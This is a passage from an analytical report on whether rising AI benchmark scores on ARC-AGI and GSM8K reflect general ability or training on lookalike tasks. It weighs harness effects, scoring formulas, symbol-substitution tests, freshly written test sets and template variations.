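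The model, the amount of computation and the test all changed between the 75.7% and 3% results, so the fall does not prove that the December result came from ARC training. The released model's fall from 53% to 3% is a fairer comparison, but the newer tasks are much harder. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, against 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. Still, the two tests share a format and a colour scheme, so the 3% suggests that familiarity with these alone did not help much.

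To find out what the 300 puzzles contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without them and run the test again. If a model is closed, only its developer can do this experiment.

### From 3% to 96%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after that. The table lists results that the foundation itself measured on hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues report the two results from late 2025, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives the one from July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later ones.

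| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| Late 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | not given | 54% |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| October 2026 | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| October 2026 | Reflection Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
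| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

A harness is the software that gives a model tasks and carries out its actions. Poetiq, a start-up, built a harness that had the model write code for each puzzle, ran the code and prompted the model for corrections. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing the model, so that part of the gain cannot come from additional training.

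*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compares seven systems and finds that their scores fell by 23% to 77% in relative terms from ARC-AGI-1 to the newer ARC-AGI-2. Average human accuracy also falls by about a fifth, from 76% to 60%. The best models no longer fit this pattern, which the survey calls universal. GPT-6.2's score falls by less than 3%, a much smaller relative drop than people's.

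Rising scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden set could mean that the newest models are better at working out complicated rules. They could also mean that the models' developers have had time to collect or generate similar tasks since the public examples appeared in March 2025.

Any company that trains on web data can pick up ARC puzzles by accident, yet in the same month Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%, Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%. Accidental exposure is therefore not enough to produce a high score. The stronger models must have had greater general ability, more deliberate practice, or both.

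Costs have fallen even faster than scores have risen. Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness cost $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher for $0.04. On ARC-AGI-1, the same DeepSeek model scored 89.0% for $0.02 per task, slightly more than the o3 preview achieved for thousands of dollars. Costs would fall this way if training on similar puzzles had replaced search at test time, but this is weak evidence for that explanation because language models have become cheaper to run on almost every kind of task.

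DeepSeek's scores at different effort settings suggest that search still matters. Going from low to maximum effort raised V4 Flash's score from 84.0% to 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 46.0% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. If training had removed the need to adapt, the extra thinking should have made little difference. The smaller gain on ARC-AGI-1 might mean that the model had practised those puzzles more, but it also had less room to improve on them.

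Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can help detect reliance on memorised answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq found many language models did much worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the public ones, probably because the public tasks were in their training data. Poetiq expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are more closely matched. It had not trained its own system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but acknowledged that the companies behind the underlying models might have. A small drop would rule out much reliance on memorised answers, but not practice on imitation puzzles.

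### Correct grids from unintended rules

Another approach is to ask a model what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format that covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give an output grid and state their rule in words.

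The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the concept the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the demonstrations but relied on something else, and those that did not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Its rule worked on the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude chose the second smallest of the least common numbers and happened to be right.

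With digits as input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. For both o3 and Gemini, about 27% of correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. On these puzzles, o3 matched people's accuracy but relied on the intended concepts less often.

The human figure is less certain than it looks because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since only about 10% of the rules the team could classify were unintended or wrong, so a real difference is still probable. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would find similar numerical shortcuts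 if they had to read digits.

A stated rule may not describe how a model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that rules and grids agreed in more than 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could still produce a matching explanation after the fact. The models also don't have settled strategies. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

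The experiment gives reason to doubt that a model that produces a correct grid has used the concept the puzzle was meant to test, but it doesn't show where the shortcuts came from. A model might sort colours by number because it practised on ARC puzzles, or because sorting is an obvious way to handle an array of digits. Researchers would need to compare models with known, differing amounts of ARC training to separate these explanations. The results also come from 2025 models, and much stronger ones may use fewer shortcuts.

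### Replacing the digits with symbols

Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, more directly for overfitting. They replaced every digit in the public evaluation tasks of both ARC-AGI versions with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The puzzles kept the same logic, so a solver that treated the symbols as arbitrary colours should have done equally well.

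GPT-5.2 did worse in both of the two runs on each test:

| Test | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance, given 400 tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 result is less certain because that test has only 120 tasks, which gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 5 points. The drops were 6 and 10 points.

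Beger and colleagues attribute the losses to training on ARC tasks in their usual digit form. That is plausible, but a model that had never seen ARC could also lose points this way. Arrays of numbers are far more common in code than arrays of punctuation marks. Language models also read text in chunks called tokens, and a string of symbols may be split less regularly than a string of digits. Making the same substitution in an unfamiliar kind of grid puzzle would help to measure how many points models lose for these more general reasons.

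Another option is to keep the digits but shuffle them, so that 3 no longer means green. This would break any link with ARC's colour scheme without introducing unusual symbols. But it could fail to detect a model trained on recoloured puzzles, as NVARC's was, because such training teaches a model to ignore which digit stands for which colour.

GPT-5.2 kept about five-sixths of its ARC-AGI-1 score in the symbol test, so most of its success did not depend on the familiar digits. The total benefit of ARC training could still be larger than the lost sixth, because a model that had learned from synthetic puzzles to look for symmetry or enclosed shapes could apply that knowledge to symbols too.

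A more drastic change is to show the puzzle as a picture. Without Python, o3's accuracy on ConceptARC fell from 77.1% with digits to 5.6% with images, partly because the models had trouble seeing the puzzle and often misjudged the grid's size. With Python, o3 produced correct grids for 29.2% of the image puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so its score understated its grasp of the concepts. A drop in accuracy after a change of presentation can therefore come from trouble with the new presentation rather than from overfitting to the old one.

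### The case for real ability

The foundation credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems they have not been prepared for, and its overfitting argument relies on this. A system that could only memorise would gain little from practising on a million puzzles if every private puzzle had a new rule. The models benefit from practice because they can apply what they have learned to similar puzzles.

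One piece of evidence for this is that models do badly on ARC when they cannot reason at test time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the latest base models, which answer without reasoning, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If exposure to public puzzles were enough, they should have done better, since they learn from much the same web data as reasoning models. But this is not strong evidence against the loop, which trains a model on reasoning traces, so the benefit might appear only when the model is allowed to reason.

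Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Such a short solution suggests that Gemini 3 Pro found the right rule almost immediately. However, the task is public, so Gemini may have seen it in training.

Reasoning models have also improved in areas where ARC practice has no obvious use. Chollet and colleagues cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's university programming finals. They see these results as signs of genuine progress, but hold that the models' reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well training has covered a subject.

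That view has become harder to defend as models have improved on less familiar tasks. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the old puzzles with interactive games, frontier systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Practice on coloured-grid puzzles alone is unlikely to explain that rise, though developers had also had six months to study the new format.

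## ARC-AGI-3: a private test made unlike the public examples

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that generator-targeted training would help less than it had on the earlier puzzles. It replaced coloured-grid puzzles with small video games, published only 25 of them, and made the 110 hidden games harder than the public ones and different in how they work. The best official scores still rose from below 1% in March 2026 to over 80% in December. Greater general ability probably explains much of the rise, and practice on imitation games may explain some. Outsiders have little evidence to separate the two.

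### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes handcrafted games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, on each turn, presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. In cd82, one of the public games, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the goal is to copy a pattern in the top-left corner. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified the effects of both keys within six moves but never their purpose, and it scored 0%.

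Each game has at least six levels. Players sometimes get through the first by luck, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. As in ARC-AGI-2, players need only Core Knowledge, and the designers avoid numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt.

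The hidden games again fall into a semi-private and a fully private set, of 55 games each. The foundation matched the public and hidden evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 but deliberately made them different in ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games are easier than the hidden games and overlap only slightly with them in mechanics, so a developer who copies the public games will cover less of the test than if the sets matched.

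This design makes a drop in score between the two sets harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but some drop was likely even without overfitting because the hidden games are harder. Scoring against human players adjusts for part of the difference in difficulty, but outsiders cannot check how much because the foundation has published its step-by-step human records only for the public games.

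To keep the games distinct, the foundation compares the lengths of programs that solve them. Two games are probably too similar if one program solves both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. Suppose the shortest solution to each game is 300 lines long. The pair fails only if a program of 300 lines or fewer solves both, which means that solving the second game adds nothing to the program's length. If the games share half of their solutions, the joint program needs 450 lines, which is only 25% shorter, and the pair passes.

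If the shortest solutions differ in length, say 200 and 400 lines, the pair cannot fail, because a program that solves both games must be at least as long as the longer solution. Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so the test may catch somewhat more in practice, but it still mainly removes near-duplicates. Two games can pass while sharing many ingredients, and a developer could cover those shared ingredients by generating imitation games.

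### Scoring by actions

The foundation scores models on how few actions they take compared with people. If a model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. It scores zero on a level it does not complete. Official runs stop after five times the human number of actions on a level, when completing it would earn only about 4%.

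Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, at half of human efficiency, scores 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10% for the game. Beating the baseline on one level can make up for slow play on another, but a game's score cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. Under the formula, a level score can reach 1.15², or 132%, although the foundation's explanation gives the maximum as 115%.

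The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it was originally the second-best player's count. The foundation relaxed it because a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players could not reach by reasoning well. The new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a point.

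In a 2025 preview contest, the winning system from Tufa Labs scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the screen and exploring those. Because the scoring counts actions, a system that learns a game after a few moves now has a large advantage over one that tries everything.

But the score counts only actions taken after the game begins. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence also counts a system's earlier experience against it, which this score does not. A model that had practised on a million similar games would need less exploration, finish in fewer actions and score higher. Measuring action efficiency therefore does not protect against generator-targeted training and may even reward it. The protection has to come from the differences between the public and hidden games, and from the foundation's rules about which systems qualify for an official score.

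### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* defines task-specific overfitting as building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those same games. To show how little a score on these games can mean, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The foundation never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard.

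Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on many synthetic lookalikes (generator-targeted training) or write a harness containing strategies for this kind of game. Either could raise scores on games the developer has never seen. The foundation's policy is therefore to give official scores to systems not specially prepared for the benchmark, and to discount gains from targeting it "to the extent possible".

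The foundation can enforce this for harnesses because it runs the official tests with its own software and prompt. It cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and a developer may have trained a model sold for general use on thousands of ARC-like games. ARC Prize announced that an independent academic panel audits the foundation's verification process, but the panel checks the testing, not the companies' training. Five frontier laboratories also sponsor ARC-AGI-3's development, which could make it awkward for the foundation to challenge them.

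Games that imitate ARC-AGI-3 are not especially hard to make. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used 20 families of them for an unrelated experiment on writing compact game-playing networks. The training loop described in the previous section would need little change to use such games, because each one already contains a verifier in the code that detects when a player has won.

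Even with full disclosure, the foundation would have to decide what counts as special preparation. A company might train its models on a wide range of generated games to make them better agents, without any interest in ARC. That training would help on ARC-AGI-3 for the same reason that training on deliberate imitations of its games would.

The available statements from developers leave most of this unresolved. OpenAI had disclosed its o3 preview's ARC training, but its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains only how it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, not whether training included similar games. Frieder is more specific about the Kaggle entry, saying that the system trained no weights on the test games and used no learned exploration policy. However, one submission switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours. Frieder's statement also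 does not cover the open base model's earlier training.

### What one harness did on two games

The foundation has some experimental evidence for excluding special harnesses. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search its record of the game. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without this harness and 97.1% with it, but scored 0.0% on another game, BP35, in both cases.

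The TR87 result supports the foundation's first conclusion, that models could read the grids well enough to play. The two results give little support for its second conclusion, that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to games the harness designers had not seen. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness seems to have helped greatly on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another.

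Only 2 of 14 people finished BP35, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87, so the harness may have failed on BP35 because the game is harder. The foundation describes the results across the full set as sharply divided but gives figures only for these two games. Letting a model search its history with code has since proved widely useful. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors, who developed the Duke harness, won first place in the 2026 contest's paper track with this approach.

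The contest gives better evidence that the public games are a poor guide. The third-placed entrant at the June milestone told ARC Prize that checks on public games had not reliably predicted leaderboard scores. The foundation intended this when it made the hidden games different.

### Scores on the hidden games

The table shows official scores on semi-private games through 2026. It includes the Claude Opus 5 score reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning.

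| Reported | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March | OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March | xAI Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Spring | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given | ARC Prize |
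| Spring | Anthropic Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not given | ARC Prize |
| July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given | OpenAI |
| July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given | The Decoder |
| September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

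Systems in the Kaggle contest also did well on hidden games, despite running offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours. As it plays, it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These teams built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so the systems would not count as unprepared under the foundation's standard.

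Several groups have reported scores near 100% on the 25 public games. These scores do not belong in the same series as scores on the hidden games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 played first, the stronger Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the better result counted. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for Opus 5 in its AVO agent system, against a baseline of 30%. That baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, so part of the increase may come from the public games being easier.

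Models released since March may also have been trained on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on these games after removing the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers. The paper notes that a model could still recognise a game from its appearance or behaviour, and it interprets its near-perfect results as saturation of the public set only.

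### Forgetting between moves

In July, OpenAI argued that the official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse at the games than it was. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its actions and short notes.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the limit allows about 42 screens. In a game lasting hundreds of moves, the model would lose most of what it had seen.

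OpenAI turned on two settings: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier private thoughts available, and compaction, which summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 got that score on the harder hidden games, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

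ARC Prize replied that it had used a standard set-up to compare companies fairly. Part of the dispute was whether its older connection to OpenAI's models lacked features that the Claude connection already had. Chollet then distinguished harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 from general settings that every customer can use. Chollet considers the general settings acceptable, even though they create "a potential parity issue", as long as the foundation reports them along with the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses.

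At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. This gap is not itself evidence of generator-targeted training, because the same model played in both cases and any practice on imitation games could have helped it both times. The harnesses differed in how much information the model could retain. The adapter would suggest targeting if it contained advice about the games, but retained reasoning and compaction are general features for long conversations.

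The higher score may also be the fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard score depends on both how well a model learns a game and how well it writes notes for itself. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, so differences in note-taking may account for much of the Standard gap.

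### Explaining the rise

An unfair early harness cannot explain most of the rise in scores, although it can explain why some were low. In March, ARC Prize told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In September, it described the Standard harness as letting a model keep notes of its choice. Under these similar conditions, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2%.

The scoring formula may make the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models look larger and more sudden than the underlying improvement in ability. A model that takes four times as many actions as the human baseline scores 6.25% on a level, while one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that starts finishing whole games will gain points quickly.

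Still, one would also expect this if developers had begun training on imitation games. They could copy the public games from March onward, and the later models had more time to benefit. The differences between the public and hidden games would reduce the value of this practice but not eliminate it, because both sets share the same controls, screen format and design rules. A model could learn general habits, such as testing each key before making a plan.

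The spring replays suggest that models had little practice with imitation games at the time. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces and found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout. A model that had played thousands of imitation games would probably have learned not to expect a familiar one.

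The same check could be useful on newer models. If a model assumed from its first move that level one was a tutorial, it might have learned the conventions of ARC-AGI-3 in training. ARC Prize's main observation about GPT-6 Astra was that it turned the rules of each game into compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This is less informative, because a model might do it through strong general reasoning or through practice on many games with hidden rules.

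There is good evidence that general ability has improved too. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, though the game is a sequel to a well-known one. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes the 2026 results, the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the AI proof of a result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations to the same abilities in planning, memory and exploration. Practice on small video games could not have produced those proofs by itself, but the proofs do not show how much such practice added to the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

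*Schema* (2026), a later paper on the harness that Zeng and colleagues introduced, concludes from results on the public games that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each cleared all 25 public games with the harness, but only 14 and 15, respectively, with their ordinary coding tools. This supports the view that official scores understated what models could do by the summer. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, because the models may have seen the public ones.

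Training on generated games can also produce general ability. *SPADE* (2026) describes a system that invents games and trains a model on them. Three versions of the open model Qwen3 improved on tests of science, code and procedural reasoning that they had not been trained on. In a second experiment, the system generated tasks that required software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model gained more on benchmarks whose structure resembled the generated tasks, with a gain of 13.9 points on the closest match. If laboratories did train on ARC-like games, the benefit could therefore be partly general and partly specific to this format.

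Targeted practice probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because the hidden games were deliberately made different from the public ones and the same models also improved a lot elsewhere. But a contribution of 10 or 20 points would be easy to miss. Unless a developer retrains the same model without that practice, the best check would be to test it on new games from a different studio, with different controls and screens. A model with broad ability should keep most of its score relative to people on those games.

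### ARC-AGI-4

With the Provider Adapter, the best models have almost no room left to improve on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", meaning whether a system can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4's subject as open-ended innovation.

The foundation will face a difficult choice in scoring such tasks. If a program can check whether an invention works, developers can generate similar tasks and train on the successful attempts, as they can with grids and games. If people have to judge the inventions, both this kind of training and the benchmark itself become slower and more expensive to run.

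## Grade-school maths: lookalike problems and freshly written tests

Researchers have published large sets of problems that imitate GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, and written new tests to check the scores. Small models trained on the imitations gained more than 20 points, and in one case about 50. Most of one such gain also appeared on new problems written by people, so memorised answers cannot be the main explanation. But the new problems follow the same design as the old ones, so they show little about whether the models became better at mathematics in general.

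### One problem as a template

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021 with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all public. Each is a short word problem about an everyday situation that requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

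Replacing the numbers in a problem with variables gives a template. For example, if someone writes a p-page letter to f friends t times a week, the number of pages written in a year is 52 × p × f × t. If p, f and t can each be any whole number from 1 to 5, this template produces 125 problems. Changing the person's name, or replacing the letters with loaves of bread, produces many more. Some templates need an extra condition. If children share sweets equally, for example, the number of sweets must be a multiple of the number of children.

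Anyone who has read a few dozen GSM8K problems could write rules for making more: an everyday setting, a few steps of simple arithmetic and a whole-number answer. GSM8K's problem writers followed much the same rules, and a language model can too.

### Training on lookalikes

*TinyGSM* (2023) describes the largest well-known attempt. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write variants of GSM8K's training problems and solve each with a short Python program. They collected 12.3 million problems, more than 1,600 for every problem in GSM8K's training set. Of about 11 million questions they checked, only 22 shared a run of 13 words with a test problem, so an ordinary search for leaks would have found almost nothing.

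They then trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on this set. Its GSM8K score rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second model of the same size, which picked the most promising of several solutions, raised the score to 81.5%. GPT-3.5, which had written all the training problems, scored 77.4%.

The researchers also trained networks from random weights, and these scored between 53.1% and 57.3%, more than Phi-1.5 scored before it was trained on the synthetic problems. A network can therefore solve over half of GSM8K after training on little except imitations of it. Ordinary pretraining still helped, since Phi-1.5's final score was about 11 points higher than that of the best of these networks.

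There is less evidence about other kinds of mathematics. The trained model scored 75.6% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, but *TinyGSM* reports no score from before training. SVAMP is also so similar to GSM8K that a gain there would show only narrow transfer.

MetaMath, a second training set from 2023, used the public training problems of both GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GPT-3.5 rewrote the problems in several ways. One was to state the original answer, hide one of the numbers and ask for that number instead. Training on MetaMath raised Llama 2 7B from about 15% to about 66% on GSM8K, and from under 3% to about 20% on MATH. The MATH gain is not good evidence of transfer, because the training set also contained lookalikes of MATH problems.

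### A newly written test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a replacement for GSM8K, called GSM1k, to find out how far leaked test items had inflated GSM8K scores. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new problem with the same number of steps. The writers were not allowed to use language models or paraphrase the examples.

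Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The team paid the workers about $180,000 in total.

GSM1k problems closely resembled GSM8K problems. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models released or trained before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets. A large drop in a model's score on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to be due to harder problems.

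The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

The largest drop was 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The same was true of Mistral Large, although the smaller Mistral models did worse. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed leaked problems from only its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether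 or not it was trained on the old ones.

With tests of this size, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 2 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little. The prompt also matters. When it used worked examples from outside GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeekMath 7B RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other prompt. This gap mainly reflects how sensitive the scores are to the way a model lays out its answer.

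Leaked problems seem to explain part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen, and models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test problems tended to drop more. But the rank correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B dropped by 7 points despite assigning the test problems fairly low probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

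### What a fresh test can't detect

Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B illustrates the limits of this method. Its developers trained Mistral 7B on MetaMath's problems and then used reinforcement learning. It scored 43.5 points higher than the original Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 39 points higher on GSM1k, so about nine-tenths of the gain carried over to problems the model could not have seen.

This is strong evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has become good at arithmetic reasoning from one that has learned GSM8K's templates. GSM1k imitates GSM8K, and so do MetaMath's problems, which a language model produced. If both are close imitations, the training set and the fresh test contain the same types of problem. In terms of the coverage model from the first section, GSM1k removes the effect of leaked items but leaves coverage almost unchanged.

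Matching GSM1k more closely to GSM8K would make generator-targeted training harder to detect, because the test would contain almost nothing new for a model that has practised GSM8K's problem types. A closer match does help with detecting memorised items, because it rules out differences in difficulty.

GSM1k is not a perfect copy of GSM8K because different people wrote it, and some of the remaining 7-point gap could come from training that fitted GSM8K's particular style and structure. Leaks could also have produced the gap. Either way, its size does not measure how much the model depends on familiar templates.

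### Changing the templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, making 50 tests of 100 problems. In other variants, they added one or two clauses that the solver has to use, or a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

The last kind of problem is called NoOp. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

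The table gives average scores for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

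Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the falls in score as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The effect of new names and numbers is the weakest part of their case. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the original analysis treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, when it is an uncertain estimate. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points, which could easily be chance, because the original score alone has a standard error of more than 3 points.

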